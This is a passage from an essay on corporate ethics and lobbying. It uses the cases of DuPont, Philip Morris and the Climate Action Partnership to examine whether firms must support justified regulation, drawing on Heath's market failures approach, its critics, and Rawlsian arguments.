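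DuPont also had much to gain. CFC prices had not risen in real terms for more than a decade, and large customers got heavy discounts. The company expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and only a few firms had the skill and capital to make them. A limit on CFCs would create a market for them. DuPont had a particular reason to want an international limit, because US producers had lost an estimated 20% of the global market as a result of earlier American restrictions on aerosols, while European firms kept selling. European producers suspected that DuPont had already made a breakthrough in substitutes. Company officials denied that expiring patents had anything to do with the decision.

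Maxwell and Briscoe attribute DuPont's change of position to profit, the political shock of the ozone hole and the threat of a strict domestic law. The timing supports a mixed explanation. CFCs were already a poor business in the early 1980s, when DuPont was still resisting controls, so profit alone does not explain why it changed its position in 1986. But concern about ozone does not explain why the company wanted 20 to 30 years for the transition when the EPA proposed ten.

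DuPont supported the Montreal Protocol, a treaty signed in September 1987 that required governments to halve CFC production by about the end of the century. In early 1988, three US senators asked the company to honour its old promise and stop production, but its chairman, Richard Heckert, replied that the evidence did not justify such a drastic step. Within weeks, a scientific panel led by NASA reported ozone losses well beyond Antarctica, and DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs completely. Governments later strengthened the treaty to end nearly all production in rich countries by 1996. In 2023, a UN-backed scientific panel expected ozone over most of the world to recover to its 1980 level by around 2040.

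DuPont later supported a phase-out of hydrofluorocarbons, the coolants that had replaced CFCs. *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, quotes a DuPont manager as saying that in this industry "you make money at the beginning and the end of a life cycle". DuPont's chemicals business became a separate company, Chemours, in 2015. The Intercept (2018) reported, based on records of a May 2017 meeting, that Chemours wanted the EPA to promote its newest coolants and hold off more environmentally friendly ones. A company that has learned to profit from good regulation may use the same skills to block further improvements.

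### Philip Morris and the Food and Drug Administration

In 1996 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claimed authority over cigarettes and issued rules to keep them from children. Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker, had already joined its competitors in suing to stop the agency. In 1998 the companies paid for a large advertising campaign against a Senate bill that would have given the FDA this authority and raised cigarette prices, and the bill failed. The companies won their lawsuit in March 2000, when the Supreme Court ruled five to four that Congress had never given the FDA authority over tobacco.

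Philip Morris then began to call for Congress to let the FDA regulate tobacco under a separate set of rules that would leave adults free to buy it. The company did not want the FDA to use its existing powers over drugs and medical devices, because the agency might have had to ban cigarettes under those powers, since nobody could show that they were safe. From 2004 it backed a bill along these lines, which the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, a health advocacy group, also supported.

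Lawsuits had forced Philip Morris to publish millions of internal documents, and in 2005 Patricia McDaniel and Ruth Malone used them to study why the company sought regulation. They concluded that it was part of a wider effort to repair the company's image, which was hurting its share price, political influence and employees' morale. The company also hoped that regulation would make lawsuits less dangerous. The documents are better evidence of motive than anything in the DuPont case, because managers wrote them for each other.

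Competitors saw another advantage for Philip Morris, which sold about half of all cigarettes in the United States, mostly under the Marlboro brand. Limits on advertising make it harder for smaller brands to win customers from a famous one. R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard opposed the bill, and critics called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". This is a version of the argument about rivals' costs in which the law makes competing more expensive but barely changes the cost of making a cigarette.

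Congress passed the bill as the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act in June 2009. It gave the FDA power over ingredients, marketing and new products. Products already on sale in February 2007 could stay on the market, while most later ones needed the agency's permission. The law stopped the FDA from banning cigarettes outright or reducing their nicotine to zero. It banned fruit and sweet flavours but not menthol, which far more smokers used. The FDA proposed a menthol ban in 2022, and the government withdrew the proposal in January 2025.

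Several of Philip Morris's competitors challenged the Act in court soon after it passed, and Philip Morris stayed out of the case. But in 2015 it joined Reynolds and Lorillard in suing the FDA over guidance that would have required permission for some changes to labels. Supporting a law in Congress does not commit a company to supporting the way an agency applies it, although much of a law's effect depends on how it is applied. The Act's effect on health is harder to measure. The share of American adults who smoke fell from about 21% in 2009 to less than 12% in 2022, but it had already been falling for decades, and taxes and electronic cigarettes also contributed.

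### The US Climate Action Partnership

In the 1990s BP and DuPont belonged to the Global Climate Coalition, an industry group that opposed limits on greenhouse gases. Both had left by 2001, when President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol, the international agreement to cut emissions. A State Department official wrote in notes that the group's input was part of the reason.

In January 2007, ten companies, including BP, DuPont, Alcoa, Duke Energy and Caterpillar, joined four environmental organisations to launch the US Climate Action Partnership. The members called for a mandatory national limit on emissions with tradable permits, and published a detailed proposal two years later. Kennard notes in *The Enemy of My Enemy* (2020) that the House of Representatives modelled its 2009 climate bill directly on that proposal.

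The companies had different things to gain. Alcoa ran nearly 70% of its aluminium smelting on hydroelectric power supplied under long-term contracts. Noranda, the competitor that threatened to move to Mexico, ran its only smelter almost entirely on coal-fired electricity. Duke burned a great deal of coal itself, so higher costs for high-emitting firms would not have helped it much. It had more to gain from how the permits were shared out.

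The partnership asked Congress to give away many permits at first instead of selling them all, and the House bill initially gave away about 85%. If permits cost $15 a tonne, a utility that emits 10 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year would save $120 million by receiving 8 million permits free. Free permits don't change the national limit, so they mainly affect who pays. The partnership's request for generous use of offsets was riskier for the climate. Offsets let a company pay for emission cuts elsewhere, perhaps by preserving a forest, and they weaken the limit if those cuts would have happened anyway.

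The bill passed the House in June 2009 by 219 votes to 212. It stalled in the Senate in 2010, which Kennard links to growing opposition among Republican voters, and the majority leader abandoned it that July without a vote. BP, Caterpillar and the oil company ConocoPhillips had left the partnership in February. Congress has not passed a national limit on carbon emissions since. Business support helped produce the bill and probably won it some votes, but it could not replace public support.

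While Duke campaigned for the bill through the partnership, it also paid dues to a coal industry group that opposed the bill. Duke left the group in September 2009, more than two months after the House vote, because some influential members would not support climate legislation.

### Which firms lobby for climate rules

Kennard used the 2009 bill to test whether competition explains this kind of support more generally. In her model, two firms sell the same product and contribute to the campaign of a politician who decides how strict a rule to impose. The rule raises both firms' costs by different amounts. The table applies her equations to a market where the number of units sold is 30 minus the price and the firms' only costs come from the rule.

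| Cost the rule adds per unit | Price | Cleaner firm's profit | Dirtier firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 10.0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 for the cleaner firm, 3 for the dirtier | 11.3 | 107 | 69 |
| 1 for the cleaner firm, 2 for the dirtier | 11.0 | 100 | 81 |
| 2 for the cleaner firm, 3 for the dirtier | 11.7 | 93 | 75 |

The cleaner firm gains only if the rule costs its competitor more than twice as much per unit. With a smaller advantage, its extra sales do not make up for its own higher costs. If a government subsidy lowers the dirtier firm's costs from 3 to 2, the cleaner firm no longer gains from the rule and stops lobbying for it. Kennard proves that the politician may then choose a weaker rule, even though the rule has become cheaper overall.

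Imports make companies less likely to support regulation. Foreign producers do not bear the cost of the rule, and if two of them enter the market, the cleaner firm needs a fourfold advantage over its domestic competitor instead of a twofold one. Alcoa's support is therefore puzzling, because the United States imported about 60% of its primary aluminium and producers had to accept the price set on the London Metal Exchange. A domestic rule could hurt Noranda without raising the price Alcoa received. Alcoa may have expected other benefits, or its stated concern about the climate may have been sincere.

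Kennard assembled data on 8,216 publicly traded US firms in 276 industries. She counted a firm as a supporter if it both reported lobbying and publicly endorsed the bill. She estimated its competitors' costs in two ways, by calculating how many of them were in areas that relied heavily on coal power and how many were in areas with coal reserves. Missing data reduced the two main analyses to 2,722 and 531 observations. An increase of one standard deviation in either measure, a fairly large difference between firms, was associated with a probability of supportive lobbying about 70% above the average rate, which was low because few firms lobbied for the bill.

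Whether a firm was itself in a coal-dependent area made little measurable difference. This surprising result fits the idea that firms care about their costs relative to their competitors'. But Kennard describes the estimates as "purely correlational", and a firm's location is only a rough guide to its costs. The results show that competitive advantage helps to predict support, but not that firms without one never offer it or that firms with one have no other reason to.

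Xcel Energy, a Colorado utility, changed sides on a state rule requiring more renewable energy. Local utilities opposed the rule in 2004, but voters approved it. Xcel then found that the rule was easy to meet and burdened its competitors' ageing gas plants much more. By 2007 it was campaigning for a stricter version. Xcel had misjudged its own interest until the law was in force, so a company's prediction that a rule will ruin it deserves some scepticism even when it is sincere.

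Kennard's model also suggests that business support comes late. When a politician has almost no interest in regulation, the cleaner firm stops lobbying, while the dirtier one keeps making contributions to prevent change. The Bush administration's first years fit this pattern, and DuPont and the Climate Action Partnership both came forward when regulation already looked likely. A duty to support regulation would therefore be most demanding when few companies have a commercial reason to speak. Their support might also achieve the least then, though it could persuade politicians to take up a bill they would otherwise ignore.

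### Voluntary measures that weaken demand for a law

A company that improves its own conduct might make regulation easier by showing that it is affordable, but it may also make regulation seem unnecessary. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports experiments on how voters, environmental activists and government officials responded when firms adopted voluntary environmental programmes. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter government rules, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part.

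The experiment makes it fairly clear that the programmes caused the change in attitudes, which records of past lobbying could not show. The experiment cannot show how often voluntary programmes have stopped a law. Egorov and Harstad (2017), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, reach a compatible result with a mathematical model of a firm, activists and a regulator. In the model, the firm regulates itself to prevent public regulation, and the activists keep up boycotts to make public regulation more likely.

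Heading off a law is not always harmful. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* notes that self-regulation can be cheaper to run, but that its benefits may be smaller than a law's and depend on whether firms are serious about it. If all the heater companies agreed to fit the safety switch and let outsiders check, a law might add little. If they agreed only to print a warning label, and legislators lost interest in the switch, the agreement would have had the same effect as lobbying against the law. A company that takes voluntary measures can reduce this risk by telling legislators plainly which harms remain.

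### Whether self-interested support is worth less

The Montreal Protocol protected the ozone layer whether or not DuPont profited from it. A company that helps pass a justified law in order to profit has still helped, so the duty of support does not depend on motive. Maxwell and Briscoe go further and recommend seeking coalitions of "the green and the greedy", because industries often contain firms that would gain from protecting the environment.

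Motive does affect how far legislators should trust what the company tells them. *For Safety or Profit?* (2019) combines a formal model with a study of domestic health and safety standards, and finds that firms sometimes seek stricter standards on their own products and get them by choosing which scientific information to provide. The selection may mislead even if each piece of evidence is accurate. A heater company that would profit from the switch has a reason to report every fire the switch would have prevented, and not to mention a cheaper design that works as well.

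Politicians can partly protect themselves by looking at who else supports the proposal. *Does Corporate Lobbying Benefit Society?* (Kaplan, Levy and colleagues, 2022) reviews competing views of lobbying and, in the case for it, cites evidence that firms are most persuasive when they join with their usual opponents. Hewlett-Packard gained credibility on electronic waste by working with environmentalists who agreed with its position. The Climate Action Partnership had the same advantage and still failed. This is not unusual, as lobbyists in a large study cited in the same review obtained no policy change more than 60% of the time. Environmental groups can also be wrong about a bill, or accept a weak one because they think nothing better will pass.

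Self-interest also makes support less dependable, as Hoffman warned. Xcel might have returned to its earlier position if its competitors had built newer plants. The leading firms in all three campaigns had something to gain, so the campaigns provide little evidence about whether companies would support a law they expected to lose money from. A duty would make the most difference for such laws.

The details of a proposal are often easier to judge than the motive behind it. DuPont's request for a global limit addressed a real competitive problem, but its request for 20 or 30 years mostly protected its existing business and its customers' equipment. If the heater company owned the patent on the switch, it could offer competitors a license at cost. It would still benefit from a rule that bound everyone, as both firms did in the two-firm model, without asking the legislature to make its rivals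 pay it for permission to compete.

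## Heath's rule against opposing regulation that corrects markets, 2004 to 2022

A company that expects to lose money under a justified law needs some reason other than profit not to fight it. The philosopher Joseph Heath found one in the argument economists usually give to defend profit. In that defence, society lets companies pursue profit because their competition generally benefits other people. Heath argued that this permission does not cover money a company makes where competition fails to benefit them. He named the idea in a 2004 essay, *A Market Failures Approach to Business Ethics*. His rules for managers include one against opposing regulation that corrects a market failure, but none in favour of supporting it.

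### How Heath derived the rule

Competition harms the firms that compete but benefits others. If two shops have unsold heaters, each can clear its stock by undercutting the other, but once both have cut their prices, they earn less than before. Heath, in *An Adversarial Ethic for Business* (2007), compared this with athletic training. If every runner trains for three hours a day, the most talented one still wins, and all of them have lost that time. Spectators get a better race, though, just as shoppers get cheaper heaters. People throughout the economy can also learn from prices which goods are scarce. Society therefore allows firms to treat each other in ways that would be unkind elsewhere, and antitrust law even forbids them to agree to stop competing.

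Economists describe the benefit as Pareto efficiency, which means that no change could make anyone better off without making someone else worse off. Suppose a heater is worth $40 to its owner, Ada, and $50 to Ben. While Ada keeps it, the outcome is inefficient, because a sale at $45 would leave each of them $5 better off. After the sale, neither can gain except at the other's expense. But if Ben's use of the heater will do $20 of smoke damage to Cara's flat next door, the sale benefits Ada and Ben by $10 in total and costs Cara $20.

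In 1954 Arrow and Gerard Debreu proved that a perfectly competitive market reaches a Pareto efficient outcome. Perfect competition requires, among other things, no externalities, equally well-informed buyers and sellers, and no firm large enough to set prices. When these conditions hold, a firm can win customers only by offering something better or cheaper, and society has a good reason to let it try. Heath concluded that a firm that profits because one of these conditions fails cannot justify its profit that way. In 1994, for example, Hungarian paprika makers were colouring their spice with ground-up paint, much of it containing lead. Buyers could not tell, and honest producers came under pressure to do the same. The government eventually had to remove all paprika from the shops.

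Heath turned the conditions into a list of instructions for managers, which he reprinted in his 2014 book, *Morality, Competition, and the Firm*. A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives most of the list. Managers should minimise negative externalities, reduce information asymmetries (gaps between what the firm and its customers know), avoid erecting barriers to new competitors, and not seek tariffs. They should also "not oppose regulation aimed at correcting market imperfections". In the 2007 essay, Heath worded this last rule slightly differently, saying that managers should not oppose changes that "have as their goal the correction of a market failure".

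Heath illustrated this rule with the car makers that had lobbied against compulsory seat belts, safety glass and catalytic converters, and the oil companies that had fought the ban on leaded petrol. He called such lobbying "doubly unethical" because the companies were already exploiting a market failure and then spent money to prolong it. The second wrong can be much larger than the first. If ten equal firms sell heaters without the safety switch, and each firm's heaters cause 20 fires a year, a firm whose lobbying delays the switch law by a year is partly responsible for 200 fires, rather than only the 20 caused by its own heaters.

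Following the rule also does unusually little harm to a firm's competitive position. Heath admitted that a firm that obeyed his whole list would probably not survive, because its rivals would keep exploiting the market failures it passed up. But a firm loses no customers to its rivals by declining to lobby against the heater law, and if the law passes, the rivals must obey it too.

Friedman's executive could still object that he owes it to the shareholders to fight the heater law if that is profitable. Heath treated the duty not to exploit market failures as part of a manager's professional ethics, like a doctor's duties to patients, which leaves it in conflict with the duty to shareholders. Von Kriegstein (2016), in *Professionalism, Agency, and Market Failures*, removed the conflict by arguing that the duty falls first on shareholders, because they seek to gain from the market. A manager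 acts for them, and nobody can acquire a right to do wrong by hiring someone else to do it. If the shareholders may not entrench a market failure for profit, their manager cannot give loyalty to them as a reason for doing it. This seems a better answer to Friedman than Heath's, since it accepts Friedman's premise that managers work for the owners.

### Whether the same premises require support

Heath's list requires only that firms not oppose such regulation, partly because he thought of business ethics as a set of limits on how a firm may compete. A good footballer tries to win within the rules and does not have to play for the spectators' sake, although their enjoyment is the point of the game. Heath held that managers likewise "need not intend the greater social good", provided that their methods of making money are consistent with it. A manager who lobbies against the heater law fails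 this test, but one who sells heaters and neither supports nor opposes the law seems to pass.

This explanation does not fit the whole list, because minimising externalities and reducing information asymmetries require a firm to act. If a heater company must tell its customers about the risk of fire, it is hard to see why it may withhold the same facts from a committee trying to protect those customers.

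The approach also has political implications that Heath did not draw. Von Kriegstein summarised it, warning that the summary was rough, as a duty to behave as if an ideal regulatory regime were in force. An ideal regime would presumably require the switch, so a heater company that followed this standard would already be fitting it. Like the safe firm in the two-firm model, the company would lose out to a less careful rival until a law bound them both. It would therefore have good reason to want the law, and its duty to its shareholders would require it to lobby for it.

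Most companies will not have fitted the switch. Heath allowed that pressure from rivals may excuse a firm for exploiting a market failure, though he did not think it makes the conduct right. He returned to this excuse at length in 2018. A company that relies on it admits that its conduct is wrong but says it cannot afford to stop alone. The heater law would let it stop, so if the company does not care whether the law passes, its excuse begins to sound insincere.

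Neither argument quite establishes a duty of support. The careful company lobbies because it will gain, and it loses that reason if the law would cost it money in some other way. The company with the excuse has a reason to welcome the law, but people can regret a practice without having to campaign against it. Similarly, a duty not to lie doesn't create a general duty to promote honesty. The philosopher Christopher McMahon, who published a similar theory in 1981, described its rules as those that follow "when the achievement of economic efficiency is taken as an end". If managers had to adopt efficiency as an end, they would have to support any regulation that efficiently served it. But Heath made profit their end and used efficiency to limit how they pursue it.

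Heath had a practical reason to prefer limits on what companies may do to a duty to improve regulation. Much of his work criticises stakeholder theory, which holds that managers must balance the interests of everyone the firm affects. According to the review of *Morality, Competition, and the Firm*, he thought this would give managers too many tasks and too many people to answer to, as has happened in state-owned companies. Managers told to improve regulation in general would face the same difficulty. An executive could defend almost any political spending as a contribution to better laws, and shareholders would have trouble proving otherwise. The duty would also have no natural limit. A company cannot campaign for a hundred bills at once, though it can refrain from opposing them all, and the theory of market failure provides no way to choose among them.

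This division of labour, in which the state designs the rules and firms produce goods within them, is a strong argument against making every company campaign for efficient law, but it does little to justify a company's silence about its own products. Heath thought that managers are usually best placed to know whether a strategy lowers costs or just shifts them onto other people, and the state needs that knowledge to design the rules. So his approach seems to support a fairly narrow positive duty alongside the rule against opposition. The heater company should give legislators its fire records and an honest estimate of what the switch costs, even if nobody has asked. Baumol wanted the polluting manager to go further and press for the rule. Heath's premises would support that only if combined with another, perhaps a duty to repair harm that the firm is already causing.

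### Bad regulation and imperfect markets

Heath's wording is too generous to regulators because it protects regulation according to its aim, and a regulation that aims to correct a market failure can make matters worse. Suppose heater fires do $10 million of damage a year. A regulation that prevents them all at a cost of $4 million is worth having. If the agency adds so many forms and inspections that the cost rises to $12 million, the country would be better off without it. Read literally, Heath's rule forbids a company to oppose either version.

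In *Moving Beyond Market Failure* (2013), Peter Jaworski raised a related objection to Heath's treatment of the pursuit of tariffs and similar favours as a way of exploiting market failure. Jaworski argued that when such rent-seeking (the pursuit of income through political favours) has bad results, the failure is the government's, and that Heath's approach needs an amendment to account for it. A firm that wins a tariff by lobbying is abusing the power to make laws, whereas one that hides a defect is abusing the market. The first abuse may be possible only because the state has that power. Anyone who asks companies to defer to regulation has to allow for both kinds of abuse.

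The objection does not justify opposing good rules. To meet it, Heath must say that regulation has to be likely to correct the failure at an acceptable cost, as well as intended to do so. Von Kriegstein included this condition in his own account by assuming that the laws in question are well crafted. He also denied that the approach allows firms to ignore inefficient laws once they are in force. There are good reasons to obey a legitimate law that is merely bad, although they do not come from the theory of market failure. A company may therefore argue against the $12 million rule while legislators are considering it, but must comply if they pass it.

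A more technical objection is that nearly all markets fail in several ways at once. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved in 1956 that if a market violates one of the conditions for efficiency, meeting more of the others will not necessarily improve the outcome. They called this the general theory of the second best. Moriarty (2019), in *On the Origin, Content, and Relevance of the Market Failures Approach*, gives the example of a government that subsidises gas, oil and coal. These subsidies distort the market in favour of fossil fuels, and adding a subsidy for solar power might do more good than removing one of them.

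The same problem can arise with a corrective rule. Suppose a competitive market in a town would sell 100 heaters a year, but the best number, counting the damage from fires, is 50. A monopolist that restricts sales to keep the price up may happen to sell exactly 50. A tax equal to the fire damage would be right for the competitive market, but it could cut the monopolist's sales to 25. Some people would then go without a heater even though they would gain from one after paying for the damage.

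Heath conceded that the theorem rules out sweeping generalisations and makes business ethics depend more on context. He responded by reasoning upwards from individual exchanges. Each voluntary exchange benefits both parties, he argued, so a firm should think of itself as a custodian of resources and avoid wasting them. He also argued that a firm can use the conditions of perfect competition as rough guides to which kinds of profit are suspect.

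Moriarty found this unconvincing. Two producers who fix a high price still benefit the customers who buy from them, since those customers would otherwise have kept their money. A firm that successfully lobbies for a tariff may also leave the politician and its remaining customers better off than if they had not dealt with it. To explain why Heath's list forbids these practices, one has to look beyond each exchange to society as a whole, and the second-best problem then returns. The rules might still produce better results than any alternative set if everyone followed them, but Moriarty noted that Heath offered no evidence of this. Steinberg (2017), in *The Inapplicability of the Market-Failures Approach in a Non-Ideal World*, had already rejected the approach for actual markets, although Moriarty thought Steinberg had overlooked Heath's attempt at a reply.

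Moriarty's criticism weakens the rest of the list more than it weakens the rule about regulation. A manager who tries to reduce externalities in general cannot know how the effort will interact with every other flaw in the economy. But the heater law is one proposal for one market, and an agency can estimate its effects with the other flaws in place, including any monopoly. This is the contextual reasoning Heath asked for, and someone other than the interested firm can do it. However, a company then has to accept the textbook point that fires are an externality and also accept, or have good reason to reject, an estimate of what this particular law would do.

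Moriarty also pointed out that Heath used "efficiency" in two senses, a difference that matters to a company that expects to lose from a law. Heath liked Pareto efficiency because it rests on mutual benefit. But almost any regulation leaves someone worse off, so it is not a Pareto improvement. At best it is a Kaldor–Hicks improvement, in which the winners gain enough to compensate the losers and still come out ahead, whether or not they pay. If the heater law saves households $10 million and costs manufacturers $4 million, it passes the Kaldor–Hicks test even if the manufacturers receive nothing. A manufacturer can fairly object that nobody has shown it a mutual benefit. The best reply is the one Bowie gave to the coal company, that a firm has no claim to an advantage it gained by leaving other people to bear its costs. But that reply depends on an idea of fairness, which Heath had hoped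 to do without.

### What regulation and ethics can each repair

Heath expected the state to correct the market failures it could and ethics to restrain firms where the law was too blunt or too expensive. Endörfer and Larue (2022), in *What's the Point of Efficiency?*, doubt that ethics can restrain firms in this way. They divide market failures according to why people cause them. Some firms know that they are exploiting a failure and do not care. Others would like to behave well but lack the information. For example, the owner of a factory on a river may not know how much pollution is efficient, because the answer is rarely zero and depends on what people downstream would accept in exchange for cheaper goods. In a few cases, firms have both the goodwill and the information but have never heard of rules like Heath's.

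Regulation can change the incentives of the first group and provide information to the second. Heath's rules seem to help only the third group, which is surely tiny. The factory cannot use them to work out how much to pollute, and it is odd to rely on the conscience of firms whose lack of conscience caused the problem. Endörfer and Larue conclude that the rules lose their moral force in most real markets.

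This is a good objection to "minimise negative externalities". It works less well against the rule on regulation, because that rule requires much less knowledge. The factory does not need to know the efficient level of pollution to let an environmental agency find out and set a limit. Endörfer and Larue also discuss failures of regulation as though they were separate from the behaviour of firms, but firms often contribute to them. The law on leaded petrol was inadequate for years in part because oil companies fought to keep it that way. A norm against that kind of lobbying would make regulation more likely to succeed, and regulation is the remedy that Endörfer and Larue think can reach unwilling firms. They are right that the worst firms would ignore the norm, but other firms, and the trade associations they pay for, might follow it.

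Endörfer and Larue propose a less ambitious theory, in which firms may make any trade they judge mutually beneficial as long as they do not discriminate unfairly or exploit market failures that foreseeably cause serious harm to others. Applied to politics, the duty not to oppose regulation would mainly cover rules that prevent serious harm. A company would do serious wrong by fighting the heater law, but perhaps no wrong by fighting a rule about the size of print on the box.

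They also show how much Heath leaves out. In one example, Ann grows red apples and has no savings. Shoppers switch to blue apples, the price of hers collapses, and she starves. No condition of perfect competition has failed, so nothing in Heath's approach counts against the outcome, and his rule does not cover a law that would help Ann. A company could lobby against unemployment insurance, redundancy pay or a ban on discrimination without opposing the correction of a market failure.

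Wayne Norman proposed widening the rule in what he called a friendly amendment to Heath's view, under the name of self-regulation. According to von Kriegstein, Norman pointed out that there are legitimate reasons to regulate markets besides efficiency, and asked firms to follow the regulations that would exist if regulators could get things right. Under this version, a company must not block a justified anti-discrimination law, just as it must not block a justified safety law. The drawback is that people disagree much more about fairness than about whether heaters should be safe, and Heath had relied on efficiency to avoid such disagreements.

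In 2016, Pierre-Yves Néron tried to develop a theory of legitimate corporate political activity, weighing market failures alongside political equality and corporate citizenship. Heath's approach is a natural starting point because it permits some lobbying and condemns the rest. Under it, a steel user may campaign against a steel tariff, but a steelmaker may not campaign for one. But efficiency can't determine how much influence a company should have. If the heater company spent $5 million on election advertising to pass the switch law, people who could not afford a single advertisement would have a complaint about equality, even if the law were efficient.

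### Telling correction from protection

Heath's two political rules, against opposing corrective regulation and against seeking protection, are useful only if a manager can tell which kind of proposal she faces, and she can't tell from its effect on her own profits. The invented figures below, in millions of dollars a year, compare each of four proposals with having no new rule. Costs are the net losses to buyers and producers, including any change in profit at the manager's firm.

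| Proposal | Fire damage prevented | Costs | Net benefit | Change in the firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A switch in every heater sold | 10 | 4 | 6 | −1 |
| A switch in domestic heaters only | 4 | 3 | 1 | −3 |
| A tariff on all imported heaters | 0 | 3 | −3 | +4 |
| A switch in every heater, and an expensive licence for new producers | 10 | 9 | 1 | +2 |

The tariff clearly does nothing about fires, because it applies equally to imported heaters with and without the switch. If imports were more dangerous, the obvious remedy would be to require the switch on them too. A manager can check most proposals the same way, by naming the harm and asking whether the rule covers every product that causes it, including her own, and exempts products that don't.

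The licence bill is a harder case because it corrects a market failure and protects established firms at the same time. It is better than no rule, so Heath's standard seems to forbid the company to block it if nothing else can pass. The company may ask legislators to drop the licence, but it may not back this bill in order to defeat the plain switch law. The switch law would do six times as much good, but it would cost the firm $1 million, while the licence bill would earn it $2 million. The domestic rule calls for similar treatment because it does a little good. The firm should ask for imports to be covered, but it should not block the rule if legislators refuse.

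Limits on competition are not always protectionist. Von Kriegstein borrows Norman's example of patents, which give inventors a temporary monopoly because firms would otherwise invest too little in new products. A licence for heater makers might have a similar defence if untrained newcomers were causing most of the fires. The manager should then be able to produce fire records that show this and explain why testing the finished heaters would not prevent the fires more cheaply.

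She will be tempted to find such a defence whenever the licence suits her firm. As a precaution, the safety staff can estimate the damage prevented before anyone works out the effect on profits, and the company can give legislators both figures. If the company would be embarrassed to publish the profit estimate, it probably should not use the damage estimate to lobby.

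## The argued duty to promote just laws and institutions, 2007 to 2010

Heath's theory sets limits on how companies may compete, so it can't require them to help pass a law without another premise. That premise could come from the philosopher John Rawls, who held that everyone has a duty to help make society just. Between 2007 and 2010, three writers argued that companies must promote just laws or institutions, although they disagreed about why.

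### Rawls's duty, and whether companies have it

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls described a natural duty of justice, which people have as people, without having promised anything. They must support and comply with just institutions that already apply to them, and must help "to further just arrangements not yet established", at least when they can do so "without too much cost" to themselves. Rawls thought that people choosing principles for their society would adopt this duty because it is the easiest way to keep just institutions stable. He was thinking mainly of large institutions, and a product standard is a small part of those. But if justice requires the heater law, the company must obey it once it passes and apparently must also help to pass it.

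Rawls placed a fairly light burden on associations such as companies. Smith (2018), in *Navigating Our Way Between Market and State*, explains this as a division of moral labour in which public institutions are responsible for justice, leaving individuals and associations free to pursue their own ends. One person can do little about how a whole society distributes income and rights, and people who had to correct every injustice themselves would have no time for anything else. But Smith distinguishes administering justice, the work of judges, legislators and regulators, from furthering it, which every citizen must do, for example by voting and paying taxes. He thinks the duty to further justice may apply to companies too. The division of labour also assumes that the state is doing its part, so companies have less of an excuse where the state has failed.

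A duty that people have does not automatically pass to a company they own or run. If companies are moral agents, as French thought, the duty may apply to them directly. Otherwise it has to come from their shareholders or managers. Von Kriegstein derives managers' duties from those of shareholders. This works for a negative duty, because a shareholder breaks it whenever the company does the forbidden thing on her behalf. The derivation works less well for a positive duty, which she may already have met elsewhere. A shareholder who votes, pays her taxes and volunteers for a fire safety charity has probably done her part, and need not do more through the heater company.

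Shareholders and managers cannot give legislators the company's fire records as private citizens, because only the company holds them. If they have any duty to promote just arrangements, sharing information that only their company has is a cheap and useful way to meet it. The case for requiring the company to fund a campaign is weaker, since citizens can give their own money to one.

Philosophers also disagree about how much Rawls's duty can establish. Valentini (2021), in *The natural duty of justice in non-ideal circumstances*, notes that many treat it as a "normative bridge" between what justice demands of institutions and what individuals must do when those institutions are unjust or missing. She questions that use. One difficulty is that even if a just state would require the switch, this does not determine whether legislators, manufacturers or neighbours must bring the law about.

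### Ostas on what lobbyists owe

Ostas (2007), in *The Law and Ethics of K Street*, applied the argument to lobbyists in Washington, where many lobbying firms have offices on K Street. He found that American law gives lobbyists great freedom, and that apparently no law directly prohibits them from lying to an official about public policy. This freedom made their personal ethics more important. He argued that lobbyists have a moral duty to cooperate with officials in creating "reasonably balanced and just laws".

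One of Ostas's arguments is that using force on others requires a better justification than one's own profit. A buyer who dislikes a seller's price can walk away, but police and courts enforce a law even against people who disagree with it. Lobbyists must therefore be able to defend the laws they seek by appealing to morality or to democratically chosen goals. His other argument extends Rawls. If the duty to support just institutions is the reason people must obey just laws, he reasoned, it should also require them to help create such laws.

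The argument from force supports less than Ostas concluded. It limits what people may lobby for, so a company that never lobbies cannot violate that limit. It also applies more naturally to a company that wants a law than to one that opposes a law, since a heater company fighting the switch rule is asking the state to leave it alone. Ostas could reply that the state also enforces existing law. If neighbours blocked a delivery of unsafe heaters, the police would make them leave, so a company that defends the current rules also relies on force.

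The argument from Rawls would apply to companies that stay silent about regulation, but a duty to help create laws goes well beyond a duty to obey them. Nobody can help write every law that ought to exist, though a company can obey every law that applies to it. Rawls himself limited how much the duty to further new arrangements can demand.

Many lobbyists see their job differently. Thomas Susman, a Washington lawyer who had chaired an American Bar Association committee on lobbying, asked whether it was up to him to weigh cheap hydroelectric power for the poor against unspoilt rivers. "I think that's Congress's role, not mine," he said. On this view, a lobbyist is like a trial lawyer, who argues for one side and leaves the decision to the court.

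Ostas accepted the comparison only where lobbying resembles a trial. In court, both sides have lawyers, the judge is impartial, the rules forbid private conversations with the judge, and the loser can appeal. He thought the public debates over drilling in Alaska and embryonic stem cell research were open enough for each side to argue only its own case. But suppose a legislature is revising the licensing requirements for morticians. The press is not interested, legislative staff know little about the trade, and the only lobbyists work for the morticians. The morticians could win a stricter standard than public health requires, keep out newcomers and raise their prices. Ostas thought they clearly may not do this, and that a lobbyist with no opponent must consider the public good directly.

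A heater company alone with a committee would therefore have to report the fires its heaters caused, present the case that an absent safety group would have made, and propose a rule it could defend without mentioning its profits. In a public debate with many participants, however, Ostas would let the same company argue only its own side against the switch, even if the law was justified. His position is therefore stricter than the duty of non-opposition when the company meets lawmakers privately, but looser when the debate is public.

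A company's permission to argue only its own side depends on everyone getting a fair hearing, which is probably uncommon. Ostas cited an estimate by the president of Public Citizen, a campaign group, that corporate interests had about 60% of registered federal lobbyists and spent well over 90% of the money. Companies often lobby against each other, so these figures do not show that every debate is lopsided. But when all the companies are on one side, an opponent with less than a ninth of their money can hardly answer them as opposing counsel would in court.

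### Hsieh, Wettstein and the duty not to harm

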